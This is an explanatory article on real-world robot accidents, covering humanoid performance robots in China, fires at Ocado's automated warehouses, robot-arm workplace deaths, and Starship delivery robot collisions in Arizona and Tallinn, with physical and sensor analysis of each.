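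The robot was probably a Unitree G1, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* treats both the model and the cause of the kick as unconfirmed. Lim (2026) writes in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* that such shows use programmed moves and that the boy had leaned in close. The Russian state outlet RT en Español reports in *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) that the parents said staff were operating the robot. Both accounts could be true, since staff could have started a programmed kick by remote control. None of these reports offers evidence that a learned policy produced the kick. Without an explanation from the park, Unitree or the police, the incident does not meet the standard for a case, even though its video spread much further than most.

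Reports of other incidents are less detailed. Several come from an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor uses AI to summarize news stories, so its statements about causes deserve little weight.

In February 2026 a humanoid about 1.6 meters tall left its preset path at a mall in Chengdu and knocked down an elderly spectator, who suffered bruising, according to 中国新闻周刊. The preset path suggests that the robot was following a script, but doesn't explain why it left the path. It may have made the same kind of error that sent the K5 into the fountain, since a walking robot that estimates its position from its steps misjudges that position when its feet slip.

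In March, a dancing humanoid hit a child in the face at a mall in Shaanxi province and kept dancing, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026). Continuing to dance is consistent with a scripted routine but doesn't prove there was one. Lim reports that a G1 hurt a child with a swinging arm the same month at a festival in neighboring Shanxi. These may be two incidents, or one that reporters placed in two provinces whose English names differ by one letter.

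At a university sports event in Xi'an, a humanoid hugged a student in the middle of a dance. OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026) attributes this to interference from drone signals. The dance was programmed, but this explanation implies that the robot also had a radio link. It doesn't specify which command the interference supposedly changed. The clearest case involving copied movement happened in a test rather than a show, when a G1 kicked an engineer while imitating a person in real time, according to OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025).

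The number of robot shows may have grown about as fast as the number of accidents, so the rise in such reports doesn't mean that each show has become more dangerous. The research firm iiMedia put China's robot rental market at about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and expected it to pass 10 billion in 2026.

### Why a scripted routine does not react to a child

A stored dance is essentially a table of joint angles, with a new row every few milliseconds. For each joint, a controller compares the angle in the table, *q*\*, with the measured angle, *q*, and sets the motor's turning force by a rule such as

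$$\tau = K_p(q^* - q) + K_d(\dot q^* - \dot q)$$

where the dots mark speeds and the two *K*s are constants that the engineers choose. The robot corrects itself hundreds of times a second, but only with respect to its own joints. The position of a child appears nowhere in the equation.

Contact can make the robot push harder. If a child's body slows the leg, *q* falls further behind *q*\*, and the force grows with the difference, up to whatever limit the engineers have set.

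Many newer humanoids place a neural network between the table of stored movements and the motors. Engineers train it in simulation to follow the stored movement without falling over, often while the simulator shoves the robot at random. This makes the robot much steadier, but the network then responds to a collision with a person as it would to any other shove. Its inputs are typically joint angles and gyroscope readings, with no camera images, so a robot that recovers well from a push may still be unable to detect a toddler. Even when a learned network controls the motors, a person may have chosen the movement it carries out, such as a kick.

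Robots can react to people who come close. Stiber and colleagues left a coffee-making arm unattended in a university hallway, with no barrier around it and a camera on its working area. When the software detected a hand there, the arm paused and a loudspeaker warned the person. The arm resumed once the hand was gone. The researchers assumed that any intrusion would involve a hand, which is reasonable for coffee, but the system would miss a child leaning in face first. The arm could also pause without falling over, which a humanoid in the middle of a kick cannot do.

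### Why a two-legged robot cannot simply switch off

A slow robot on wheels can usually cut its power, lock its brakes and stand still, although some have stopped in dangerous places. A humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so it falls if it loses power.

The fall is quick. Treat the robot as a weight on top of a pole of length *ℓ*, leaning slightly at an angle *θ*<sub>0</sub> when the motors go dead. While the lean is small, it grows as

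$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\left(t\sqrt{g/\ell}\right)$$

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. With the weight 0.7 meters up and a starting lean of 2 degrees, the robot passes 30 degrees after about 0.9 seconds and hits the floor roughly 0.3 seconds later. A real robot's knees would buckle, so it would crumple instead of toppling like a pole, but it would come down at least as fast.

A 35-kilogram robot of that height releases about 240 joules when it falls, while the much heavier K5 carries about 14 joules when patrolling at 1 mile per hour. The floor absorbs most of the energy of a fall, but a child underneath would absorb some of it. An emergency stop that cuts power therefore protects people across the room from a runaway robot but endangers anyone next to it, because it can fall on them.

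Freezing in position is no better during a kick. The robot is on one foot with its leg and trunk moving, so momentum can tip it over if the joints lock. The safest response may be to put the foot down and then stand or squat, but this takes perhaps a second and requires working motors, battery and balance software, any of which a fault may have disabled. A compromise is to make the motors resist movement without holding a position, which lets the robot sag to the ground but still requires empty floor.

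Cutting power is the right response once the robot is lying down. The Online Citizen reported that a G1 lost its balance in front of a crowd earlier in 2026, fell and thrashed its limbs, hitting a man and making his nose bleed. The robot may have thrashed because its balance software kept running on the ground, where no leg movement could bring it upright, but this is a guess.

Falls are still common, even among new robots run by experts. In August 2026 humanoids preparing for robotics events in Beijing crashed into barriers, thrashed and broke at the waist, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026). In October Unitree's H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip at a company event, one day after the robot's unveiling. Unitree had not explained the fall when Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo*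 (2026) appeared.

No command can make a kicking humanoid safe immediately, so the audience has to be kept at a distance. Suppose the leg reaches 0.7 meters, the operator takes half a second to react, the robot needs another second to put its foot down, and a child runs in at 1.5 meters per second. The floor has to be clear for almost 3 meters around the robot when the kick begins, and more if the robot drifts off its mark. A railing can keep that space clear whether the kick came from a script, an operator or a neural network. According to 中国新闻周刊, the shows in Xiangyang, Urumqi and Chengdu had no physical barrier.

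Huang's park has four regular operators and posts a second person to watch for safety at every show. It bans large, fast movements while the robot interacts with children, and staff must clear the crowd before any big move. He said other venues usually keep the robot on a stage, or put up tape and have someone watch. These precautions rely on self-discipline, because the industry has no common standard and operators don't know how much precaution is enough.

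## Warehouse fires at Ocado and a worker killed by a robot arm in South Korea

Unlike the Chinese robot shows, automated warehouses keep out the public, and their owners can adapt the building to the robots. Serious accidents still happen in such buildings, so unpredictable surroundings are not the whole problem. Fire destroyed one of Ocado's British grocery warehouses in 2019 and damaged another in 2021, and in 2023 a robot arm killed a technician at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea.

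### How Ocado's grid works

Ocado, an online supermarket that also sells its warehouse technology to other grocers, keeps its goods in plastic crates stacked directly on one another. A grid of rails runs over the stacks, and box-shaped robots drive along it. A robot stops above a stack, lowers a gripper and lifts out the top crate. If the order needs a crate further down, robots first move the ones above it to other stacks. The crate then goes to a station where a person takes out the customer's items.

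At Erith, in southeast London, the stacks are up to 21 crates deep. Each of the site's two grids is the size of three football pitches and has more than 1,700 robots, according to Ingenia's *Hives of activity*. Paul Clarke, then Ocado's chief technology officer, said the robots could never work fast enough if they moved around "dodging one another". Instead, a central system plans every movement and communicates with each robot ten times a second. It clears a robot to enter a square only after the previous robot has reported leaving it. The article, first published ten months before the Erith fire, concluded that this method "ensures robots don't collide", even if one breaks down.

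That holds only if each robot is where the system has recorded it and can stop within the squares reserved for it. Ingenia reports that robots pass each other at 8 meters per second, less than 10 millimeters apart. This is probably the combined speed of two robots, since the security trade outlet IFSEC Global gives a robot's top speed as 4 meters per second. At that speed, a robot covers 40 centimeters between messages. If it slows by 4 meters per second every second (an invented figure), it needs 2 meters to stop. If a spill on the rails halves its grip, it needs 4 meters, and the system may already have given the extra squares to another robot.

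### The Andover fire

Ocado's warehouse at Andover, in Hampshire, had two smaller grids, one chilled and one at room temperature, each about 120 meters long, 80 wide and 6 high. The grids were not designed for people to enter. The building had no openings high in its walls, which protected the food but gave firefighters fewer ways in.

Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) uses Ocado's security footage to reconstruct how the fire started. At 1:41 a.m. on 5 February 2019, electricity arced while a robot was charging. Euronews (2019) reported that Ocado, its insurer FM Global and the fire service traced the arcing to a fault in a first-generation charging unit at the edge of the room-temperature grid, and that the fault set fire to the robot's plastic lid.

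The warehouse's air-sampling smoke detection system failed to detect the fire. An engineer saw the flames at 2:15. Staff tried to put the fire out, and the sprinklers came on at 2:26. Staff then switched the sprinklers off for five minutes, and the fire grew significantly. When they realized it was still burning, they turned the water back on and called the fire service, about an hour after the fire had started.

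On 6 February, Ocado told investors that the fire "was not contained as we believed" and had spread overnight, bringing down part of the roof (*Incident continued at Andover Customer Fulfilment Centre*, 2019). The fire burned for four days. Crews from Hampshire and six other fire services tried water jets, compressed-air foam and ultra-high-pressure lances, but could not reach the fire deep inside the stacks. Some residents had to leave their homes.

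Some firefighters had to dodge robots that were still moving around the grid, according to an online repost of the Times article *Ocado robots at Andover warehouse 'hampered' firefighters*. Neither of the fire authority's two published reports mentions this. If this is true, nobody had put the robots into a safe state before sending people onto a structure built only for machines.

The building was a total loss. Ocado wrote down £111.8 million in assets. Ocado Group's *Final Results* for the year counted £23.8 million of insurance money against that loss to date. BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* reported that the company also planned to cut 400 jobs.

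Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority treated the late call and the sprinkler shutdown as contributory factors. Its follow-up two months later, *Presentation* (2019), concluded that, given those factors, firefighters could not have saved the building. The times are reliable because they come from video. The judgments deserve more caution because the service was reviewing its own performance and openly meant the first report to support its policy of promoting sprinklers.

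It is less certain that uninterrupted sprinklers would have contained the fire. In IFSEC Global's *Ocado blaze* (2019), an expert from the Fire Protection Association warned that dense automated storage creates "conditions sprinklers weren't designed for". The article was published while investigators were still looking for the cause.

### How a charging fault spread

A rare error becomes likely after enough repetitions, as with the hotel guest's snoring. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 robots each charge ten times a day, and one charge in a million produces a dangerous arc. The fleet charges 3.65 million times a year, so its operator would expect three or four arcs a year. A single robot would produce one about every 274 years on average.

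An ordinary warehouse has aisles for forklifts, and these gaps slow a fire's spread from one rack to the next. Ocado's grid eliminates the aisles to save space, so a burning robot sits directly on top of plastic crates full of packaged food, with thousands more crates around them. Once the fire gets down between the stacks, the narrow gaps can act as chimneys. Water from ceiling sprinklers lands on the robots and the top crates, and open crates catch some of the water before it can reach a fire lower down.

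Fire engineers often approximate the early growth of a fire as

$$Q = \alpha t^2$$

where *Q* is the heat it gives off per second, *t* the time since it took hold and *α* a constant that depends on the fuel. Under this rule, a fire left alone from the 34th minute, when the engineer saw the Andover fire, to the 60th, when staff called for help, would become about three times as powerful. The sprinklers will have changed the real figure, but the rule shows why half an hour of amateur firefighting could matter so much.

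Robots built to the same design share its weaknesses, so a fault can also affect many of them without a fire spreading between them. Ocado was fortunate that it had used the faulty type of charger only at Andover. It removed the robots' plastic lid, which had no practical purpose, and added smoke detectors close to the equipment, according to Logistics Manager's *Ocado fire caused by battery charger fault*. It also planned to put heat sensors in the room-temperature storage grid, where the fire had started. The chilled grid already had them.

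These changes were ordinary fire engineering. The investigators did not blame the robots' navigation or the system that directed them, and improving the software for either would not have stopped the lid from burning.

### The Erith fire

The London Fire Brigade was called to the Erith fire at 12:42 p.m. on 16 July 2021. It sent 15 engines and about 100 firefighters, and had the fire under control by 2:17 a.m. the next day. About 800 staff had left before the crews arrived, and no injuries were reported, according to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021).

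In its *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021), Ocado Group blamed the fire on a collision between three robots on the grid. According to Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado's Erith CFC* (2021), early news reports had mentioned two robots, and the fire brigade still considered the cause unclear. The collision is therefore the company's explanation, though Ocado had little reason to invent it, since its main product is a fleet of robots designed not to collide.

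Ocado's statement leaves out why the clearance system allowed the crash and how the crash started a fire. A robot may have skidded, come off its rails or reported the wrong position. The impact may then have crushed a battery or cut a cable, causing a short circuit. These are guesses based on how such machines work.

The Erith fire damaged less than 1% of the grid. Ocado credited measures it had introduced after the Andover fire, as did its chair, Rick Haythornthwaite, in Ocado Group's *Annual Report and Accounts 2021*. That may well be right, but the fires also differed in other ways. The Andover fire started at night, and nobody noticed it for half an hour. The Erith fire started with hundreds of people in the building, and Ocado reported that the sprinklers and the evacuation went to plan. A prompt call to the fire service and uninterrupted sprinklers might have limited the damage at Andover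 even without the later redesign.

The fire disrupted Ocado's business far more than it damaged the grid. The company lost about 300,000 customer orders and £35 million in revenue, Davey reported for Reuters. Other robots can take over from a broken one within moments, but they cannot work around a burning grid or an evacuated building. The warehouse was running again within two days, though temporary safety measures kept it below full capacity until November. Ocado put its operating losses from the disruption at around £10 million.

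Tim Steiner, Ocado's chief executive, later blamed both fires on the "old robot" design. "With the new robots, nothing would have happened," he said, according to Grocery Gazette's *Ocado pledges to stop robots burning down warehouses*. Ocado had stopped shipping the old model to its retail customers that year. His claim leaves out other causes of the Andover fire. A robot without a plastic lid might not have caught fire, but Ocado's own inquiry found the fault in a charger, and the fire grew because a detector failed and people reacted badly.

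### A worker on a running grid

Nobody died in the Ocado fires, but robot grids are also dangerous to the people who have to climb onto them. In September 2024 a 27-year-old man died at a distribution center in Ravenhall, near Melbourne, after coming into contact with a running robot. In 2026 the state's safety regulator, WorkSafe Victoria, charged the department store chain Myer and the warehouse robot supplier GeekPlus Australia (*Department store and robotics supplier charged after warehouse fatality*, 2026).

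The regulator alleges that the entrances to Myer's grid lacked an interlocked barrier, which stops the machines when someone opens it. It also alleges that both companies failed to ensure that the power was off before anyone entered, and that GeekPlus did not supervise its employees well enough to keep them off the live grid. The court scheduled a preliminary hearing for 28 September 2026.

If they are correct, the grid was a controlled space only as long as everyone stayed off it.

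### The death in Goseong

On the evening of 7 November 2023, a man in his forties was checking a robot's sensor at a bell pepper sorting center in Goseong County, South Gyeongsang province. He worked for a company that installs industrial robots. The robot, an arm that lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets, grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt. He died of injuries to his head and chest.

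The arm was a fixed, single-purpose industrial robot, unlike a sidewalk delivery robot, but news coverage made the incident sound like a failure of machine perception. The next day, the South Korean news agency Yonhap, citing police, reported that the robot had apparently identified the man as a box, according to The Korea Times (2023). Asia Business Daily stated the mistake as fact in its headline, *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*, and Global News' *Robotic arm crushes man to death in South Korean vegetable packing factory* (2023) told Canadian readers that the robot could not tell the man from a box of vegetables.

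A day later, police gave the Associated Press a different account. In Kim's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, Kang Jin-gi, head of investigations at the Goseong police station, described the robot as "a machine that simply picks up boxes and puts them on pallets", with no advanced AI. An unnamed officer who was not authorized to speak said security video indicated that the man had approached the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered it. The officer said it was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box".

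Both versions came from police, so reporters did not simply invent a story. The later version is more credible because it is more detailed and refers to video, although its most important part relies on an anonymous source.

Police said early evidence pointed more to human error than to a defect, but they were still examining the machine's design. They do not appear to have published an outcome since. "Human error" also explains little when the man's job was to stand near the arm and test it. The plant may have given him no practical way to do that safely, or he may have skipped a safe method that it did provide.

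Another of the deaths Kim mentions is probably the one at a milk factory in Pyeongtaek in 2022. Prosecutors found insufficient evidence to charge the dairy's chief executive under South Korea's law on serious workplace accidents, according to Asia Business Daily's *Maeil Dairies Cleared of Serious Accident Charges*. That decision concerned the executive's criminal liability and doesn't establish whether the machine was safe.

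### Why the sensor could not tell a man from a carton

Police have not published the design of the Goseong machine, but many box-handling arms rely on a light beam that crosses the end of the conveyor to a receiver. When a box blocks the beam, the receiver's signal changes, and the controller starts a stored sequence in which the arm moves to a fixed point, closes its gripper, lifts, and carries the load to the pallet.

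The signal has only two values, blocked or clear. A carton blocks the beam, and so does a forearm. Let *s* stand for "the beam is blocked". The odds that the object is a person are then

$$\frac{P(\text{person}\mid s)}{P(\text{box}\mid s)} = \frac{P(s\mid\text{person})}{P(s\mid\text{box})}\times\frac{P(\text{person})}{P(\text{box})}$$

The first fraction on the right compares how reliably a person and a box block the beam. Both block it almost every time, so the fraction is close to 1, and the signal leaves the odds of a person rather than a box almost unchanged.

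In normal operation this hardly matters, because a fence keeps people out and nearly everything that reaches the beam is a box. Once a technician steps inside, the object is much more likely to be a person, but the program still treats every blocked beam as a box. This is a small, mechanical example of distribution shift.

If the anonymous officer was right, even a perfect box detector would not have prevented the death, because the man was holding a box in front of the sensor. A camera with good recognition software that had to label the scene either "box" or "person" might have correctly labeled it "box". The machine needed a separate check that nobody was within the arm's reach, and that check had to override everything else.

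The usual protection during repairs is lockout, in which the worker cuts the power and padlocks the switch so that nobody can turn it back on. This is awkward for testing a sensor, which needs power. One option is to cut power only to the arm's motors and read the sensor's signal on a display. For tests that require the arm to move, many industrial robots have a slow mode that works only while the worker holds down a switch. It is unclear which of these options the Goseong plant offered.

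Ten years before the Goseong accident, a regulator had published an account of nearly the same accident. WorkSafe WA's *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013) describes a death at an Australian fertilizer factory, where a worker accidentally triggered a light sensor and a palletizing arm trapped him against steel rollers. He had entered the fenced area with the power on. The fence had an unguarded gate, added after the robot went into service, and a gap wide enough to squeeze through.

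Similar deaths have continued. In June 2025, a temporary worker checking equipment on a Japanese welding line leaned between a transfer robot and the frame that holds the parts. The robot trapped the worker, who died in January 2026, according to the Shizuoka Labour Bureau's *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)* (2026).

### Deaths and injuries in American workplaces

People in the United States have also died while checking or repairing robots. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the national census of fatal work injuries for terms such as "robot" and "driverless" and read each matching description. He found 41 deaths in 26 years. Stationary robots accounted for 34 of them (83%), and in 32 cases a robot moving under its own power struck the victim.

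At least 24 of the 41 died during maintenance. The descriptions gave the type of work in 17 of those cases, and 12 of the 17 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. A person doing this work has a reason to be inside the fence and may want the machine to stay on.

The descriptions mentioned maintenance for 8 of 19 deaths in the first half of the period and 16 of 22 in the second. Part of this increase may be due to the census allowing much longer descriptions from 2011. The 83% figure can't show that fixed arms are more dangerous than mobile robots, because most robots in American workplaces over those years were fixed arms in factories, and Layne had no count of the hours people spent near either kind.

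Deaths stayed roughly level across five-year periods, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot in the United States therefore probably fell, although worldwide installations are only a rough guide to American ones.

Nonfatal injuries are more common than fatal ones. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of federal severe-injury reports that found 77 robot-related incidents from 2015 to 2022. That analysis pointed to gaps in guards and collision-avoidance systems.

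Their own study collected 1,076 robot injury claims from a single state, the largest such collection so far. About 85% involved only medical care or at most a week off work. Around a fifth of all claims came from overexertion and similar strain, such as hurting one's back while loading parts, which no collision sensor would prevent.

The number of claims fell by 51% over the two decades, and claims for longer absences fell by 61%. This is encouraging because robots were becoming more common at the time, but the study does not show how much of the fall came from safer robots and how much from changes in Ohio's industry or its insurance claims.

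Suresh and colleagues classify about three quarters of the claims as involving collaborative applications, in which people and arms share a workspace. This finding is probably less alarming than it looks, because the category may include many traditional arms. Arms sold specifically for collaborative work reached the market only around 2008. The researchers also had to infer the type of robot from descriptions of one to three sentences, and they counted tasks such as welding and material handling as possible collaborative applications.

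More recent deaths are harder to count. *Accident Search Results*, from the federal workplace safety agency OSHA, includes a worker crushed by a robot arm in February 2024. But a search for "robot" also returns a death from natural causes and the death of a worker who was lubricating machine rollers, so the number of results can't simply be added to the total of 41. Even so, these workplace records are far better than anything available for robots in public spaces, where no comparable count exists.

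## Starship delivery robots in a campus injury in Arizona and a bus crash in Tallinn

Outside the workplace, most of what the public learns about robot injuries comes from police, lawyers and the companies involved, as it did after two accidents with delivery robots made by Starship Technologies. In September 2023, one robot knocked down a parking attendant at Arizona State University. In October 2026, another drove in front of a city bus in Tallinn, the capital of Estonia, and up to nine passengers were injured when the driver braked.

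### The injury at Arizona State University

Trudy Perez was 73 and working in a campus parking garage when a Starship delivery robot hit her. According to the police report quoted in 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*, the robot ran into her after "abruptly changing direction", and she fell. It began to drive away, but while she was still on the ground, it "abruptly goes into reverse again and heads toward" her.

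The report's present tense suggests that the officer was describing a video, and Starship did give police the robot's footage, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). If the officer was describing a video, the report is good evidence of how the robot moved, but not of why it moved that way.

A Starship employee asked police for Perez's contact details so that he could offer her the company's insurance information and "promo codes" for its food deliveries. Sharing insurance details is normal after a collision, but delivery companies give promo codes to customers who have had a problem with an order, and nothing suggests that Perez had ordered anything.

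Perez has since sued Starship, and the case reached the news in July 2026. She alleges that the robot crossed in front of her, then reversed and knocked her down as she walked behind it. She also alleges that Starship failed to operate the robot safely and that she suffered a fractured spine, which her lawyers say caused "lifelong impairment". The police officer at the scene noted only a cut on her arm. This is consistent with her claim, because an officer couldn't have seen a fracture and, according to the lawsuit, it was diagnosed later, but she will have to show that the fall caused it. No ruling or settlement had been reported by early December 2026.

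Some coverage described more impacts than the police did. The headline of Cortright (2026), *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, describes the robot "repeatedly striking" her, and Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, writes that it allegedly rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. The passages that 404 Media quotes describe one collision and a second approach, but no second impact. The claim of repeated impacts may come from the lawsuit, in which case it is still an allegation.

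It is not known why the robot reversed. A planner that finds the way ahead blocked may pick a path behind the robot, and a wheeled robot can drive backward as easily as forward. But someone who lets a robot pass and then steps behind it reasonably assumes it will keep going.

If the robot reverses at 1 meter per second and brakes as in the earlier examples, it needs 47 centimeters to stop. It would stop 3 centimeters short of a person passing half a meter behind it, but only if its rear sensors detected her at once. A short pause and a warning sound before every reversal would give her time to move away.

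The second reversal is stranger. The software may have been switching between two paths that scored almost equally, or retrying a maneuver that the collision had interrupted. A remote operator may also have taken over and been backing up to look at Perez. These explanations could look the same on video.

The robot's impact probably caused little of the injury directly. An empty 38-kilogram robot moving at 1 meter per second carries 19 joules. A 65-kilogram adult whose center of mass drops by 0.8 meters releases about 510 joules, more than 25 times as much. A low robot that catches someone behind the legs only has to start the fall. Limiting a robot's speed and weight therefore protects people, especially older people, less than the low impact energy suggests.

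### The crash in Tallinn

At about 6 p.m. on Monday, 26 October 2026, a delivery robot coming from Tehnika Street entered the crossing at the junction with Luise Street on a red light. Tallinn Transport, the city-owned bus company, said the bus driver and other road users noticed it approaching. *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reported that the driver braked sharply and standing passengers fell. The bus still hit the robot. *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* (Kaper, 2026) reported that a bus camera recorded the collision and the robot sliding across the road.

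The robot was making deliveries for Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing and delivery company. Starship had developed the robot and, according to The Machine Record, was operating it.

The injury count comes from Tallinn Transport, which said "up to nine". Later coverage reported nine, and Wilkins wrote "at least nine". Tallinn Transport is not a neutral source, since its driver braked and its passengers fell, but Starship does not dispute that its robot crossed on red.

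As in Arizona, the injuries came from falls. A 38-kilogram robot is no danger to people inside a bus unless the driver tries to avoid it. To stop from speed *v* within a distance *d*, a vehicle has to slow down at a rate of

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d}$$

The bus's speed and braking distance in the Tallinn crash are unpublished. A bus traveling at 40 kilometers per hour that brakes to stop at a line 50 meters away decelerates at about 1.2 meters per second squared, which standing passengers can usually manage. If the driver has only 15 meters, the deceleration is about 4.1 meters per second squared, and passengers who aren't holding on tightly will fall. A robot's low weight and speed don't protect the passengers of a vehicle that swerves or brakes to avoid one.

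### How a robot reads a pedestrian signal

Pepe Aaviksoo, Starship's chief operating officer, attributed the misread signal to darkness, a lit billboard behind the traffic light that interfered with the robot's reading of it, and signals that lined up from the robot's position. The fullest version of this explanation is in 凤凰网's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026), a Chinese retelling of Argentine coverage.

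Starship has not published how its software reads signals. A common method begins with the map, which records where the pedestrian lamp is. From its own position and heading, the robot calculates where that lamp should appear in the camera picture. A lamp at distance *Z* ahead of the camera and *X* to one side appears at

$$x = f\,\frac{X}{Z}$$

pixels from the center, where *f* is a property of the camera, say 1,000 pixels. The same rule gives the lamp's height in the picture and its size.

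The alignment of the signals matters here because *x* depends only on the ratio of *X* to *Z*. A pedestrian lamp 12 meters away and 1 meter to the right appears 83 pixels from the center, as does a vehicle lamp 24 meters away and 2 meters to the right. If the first lamp is 20 centimeters wide and the second 30, they also look similar in size, at about 17 and 13 pixels.

Pedestrian and vehicle lamps are normally easy to tell apart by their height, but Lawler notes in *The time a human-driven car ran over an autonomous robot* that a Starship robot is less than two feet tall. In an example with invented figures, a pedestrian lamp is 2.5 meters up and 12 meters away, and a vehicle lamp is 4.5 meters up and 24 meters away. The two line up for a camera half a meter above the ground, while an adult whose eyes are at 1.6 meters sees them 2.6 degrees apart. A junction that is clear to the people who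 use it can therefore confuse the robot.

A green lamp that appears next to a red one is more dangerous than two signals in exact alignment, where the nearer signal hides the farther one. A one-degree error in the robot's heading shifts a lamp's expected position by 17 pixels, a full lamp's width, so the software may examine the wrong light.

Such a mistake could also go unnoticed for a long time. A vehicle signal that faces the same way as the pedestrian signal usually controls traffic moving parallel to the crossing, and the two are often green together. A robot that read the wrong one would still judge correctly when to cross on most trips. It would misjudge when the pedestrian signal turned red first, as it often does to let slow walkers finish crossing, or when a separate turning phase began. The signal timing at the Tallinn junction is unpublished, so this is only one way the error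 could have happened.

Once the software has found a lamp, it has to determine the color. In the dark, a camera lengthens its exposure to pick up the street, and a bright lamp then overloads the sensor. For each of the three color channels, the recorded value is roughly

$$p_c = \min(255,\; tL_c)$$

where *t* is the exposure and *L<sub>c</sub>* the light in that channel. Suppose a red lamp gives red, green and blue values of 200, 20 and 10 at a short exposure. At an exposure 20 times longer, they become 255, 255 and 200, which is a pale yellow. A green lamp with values of 20, 200 and 100 becomes pure white. The two colors that mattered most are now nearly the same.

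The software can fall back on the lamp's position, since red is at the top. But for that it needs to see the outline of the signal's housing. Darkness can hide the outline, and the software then can't tell whether the one bright disk is the upper or the lower lamp.

An illuminated advertisement makes both steps harder. It can scatter light inside the lens, wash out the edge of the housing, or put a patch of green where the green lamp would be. It can also cause the camera to shorten its exposure, which helps if the lamp is overexposed but darkens everything else. Signals often have a black plate behind them to block out the background, but the plate does little against a much larger screen.

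Software usually checks several frames before it accepts a color. If each frame has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, five frames in a row will all be wrong only once in 100,000 times. But a robot waiting at a curb takes almost the same picture each time, with the same billboard in the same place, so checking five frames is little more reliable than checking one.

Crossing on red can kill someone, while waiting unnecessarily only delays the robot by a minute, so it should cross only when its software is nearly certain that the light is green. However, neural networks can be very confident about scenes unlike those they were trained on, and a strict threshold doesn't help if the network assigns a 99.99% probability to the wrong color.

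Aaviksoo also said that the robot's light sensor had not worked properly and that Starship would fix it, according to 凤凰网. The statement passed through several languages, so he may have meant either a broken part or software that misread the image from a working camera. A broken part would be a maintenance problem in one robot, while a scene with darkness, a billboard and aligned signals would be hard for any robot of that type.

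"There are many lessons to be learned, but exceptional situations do occur," he said. Yet darkness in late October is not exceptional in Estonia. The clocks had gone back the day before, so this was the first Monday of the season when 6 p.m. traffic ran more than an hour after sunset. Advertisements and signals stay in one place, so a survey of the crossing after dark could have found the problem. The exact combination of these conditions, or the robot's position at the curb, may have been rare.

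Starship's detour around the junction removes one dangerous crossing, but illuminated advertisements stand near traffic lights all over the world. A broader remedy is to mark such crossings on the map and require a person's approval to cross them after dark. Some cities also transmit the state of their signals by radio or over the internet, so a robot there does not have to read the lamp.

### Why the robot did not stop for the bus

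Starship's published explanation of the Tallinn crash covers the traffic signal but doesn't address the traffic itself. A pedestrian who misreads a signal will usually still notice a bus, which is also one of the largest and easiest objects for radar or a camera to detect.

At 4 miles per hour, a robot takes about 4.5 seconds to cross an 8-meter road, and in that time a bus at 40 kilometers per hour covers 50 meters. The robot therefore has to track vehicles at least that far away. But vehicles also approach a crossing when their light is red, so a robot that waited whenever one was approaching might never cross a busy street.

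The software has to assume that drivers will stop when the pedestrian light is green. The traffic check therefore depends on the signal reading, and misreading the light's color once can make both fail. The robot then treats the approaching bus as if it were about to brake.

A better check would test that assumption as the bus gets closer. By the braking formula above, a bus still doing 40 kilometers per hour at 25 meters would have to slow by about 2.5 meters per second every second, twice as hard as in a comfortable stop, so it probably won't stop. But it is still more than two seconds away, and a robot that needs 1.1 meters to halt could often stop before reaching the bus's lane. It is unknown whether Starship's software makes such a check, or whether the robot slowed down at all.

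A delivery robot had already hit a bus in Tallinn in April 2020. According to Daily Baltic, it struck the right wheel of a route 24 bus that was turning in the Mustamäe district, and nobody was hurt. Because the robot hit the side of a turning vehicle, the accident has more to do with predicting a bus's path than with reading a signal. It showed that robots and buses could collide at the city's junctions, but it is a poor basis for claiming that Starship had six years' warning of the 2026 failure.

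### The remote operator's part

It is unclear whether a remote operator approved the Tallinn crossing. Aaviksoo's explanation concerns the robot's sensors, which suggests that the software decided by itself, but it does not rule out an operator's approval. An operator who did approve the crossing may have been looking at the same overexposed picture, and human approval is a weak safeguard when the human and the software depend on the same camera.

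A person with full control of a vehicle can still make a mistake at an intersection. On 23 July 2026, an operator about 15 kilometers away was steering a Bliq taxi through Tallinn when it collided with another car. Police said the operator had stopped at a red light and then driven into the intersection, according to IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas*. Bliq said the vehicle's systems had worked normally. Estonian law treats the remote operator as the driver.

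The same gap exists in the Arizona case. Josh Kolsrud, a lawyer interviewed by KYMA, said state law requires a person to monitor delivery robots remotely. Someone watching the video would have had at least a moment to stop the wheels between the fall and the second reversal. Neither the quoted parts of the police report nor the coverage of the lawsuit mentions what the remote monitor did or how many other robots they were watching.

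### What the robots did after the collisions

Loštšin (2026) reported in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, for the public broadcaster ERR, that the robot was gone by the time police arrived. "The robot fled, if you can put it that way," a Tallinn Transport official told ERR. The company added that leaving an accident without meeting the legal duties of those involved may be an offense. Andrei Novikov, a member of its board, said police would have to establish what happened and why the robot drove away. No findings appear to have been published yet.

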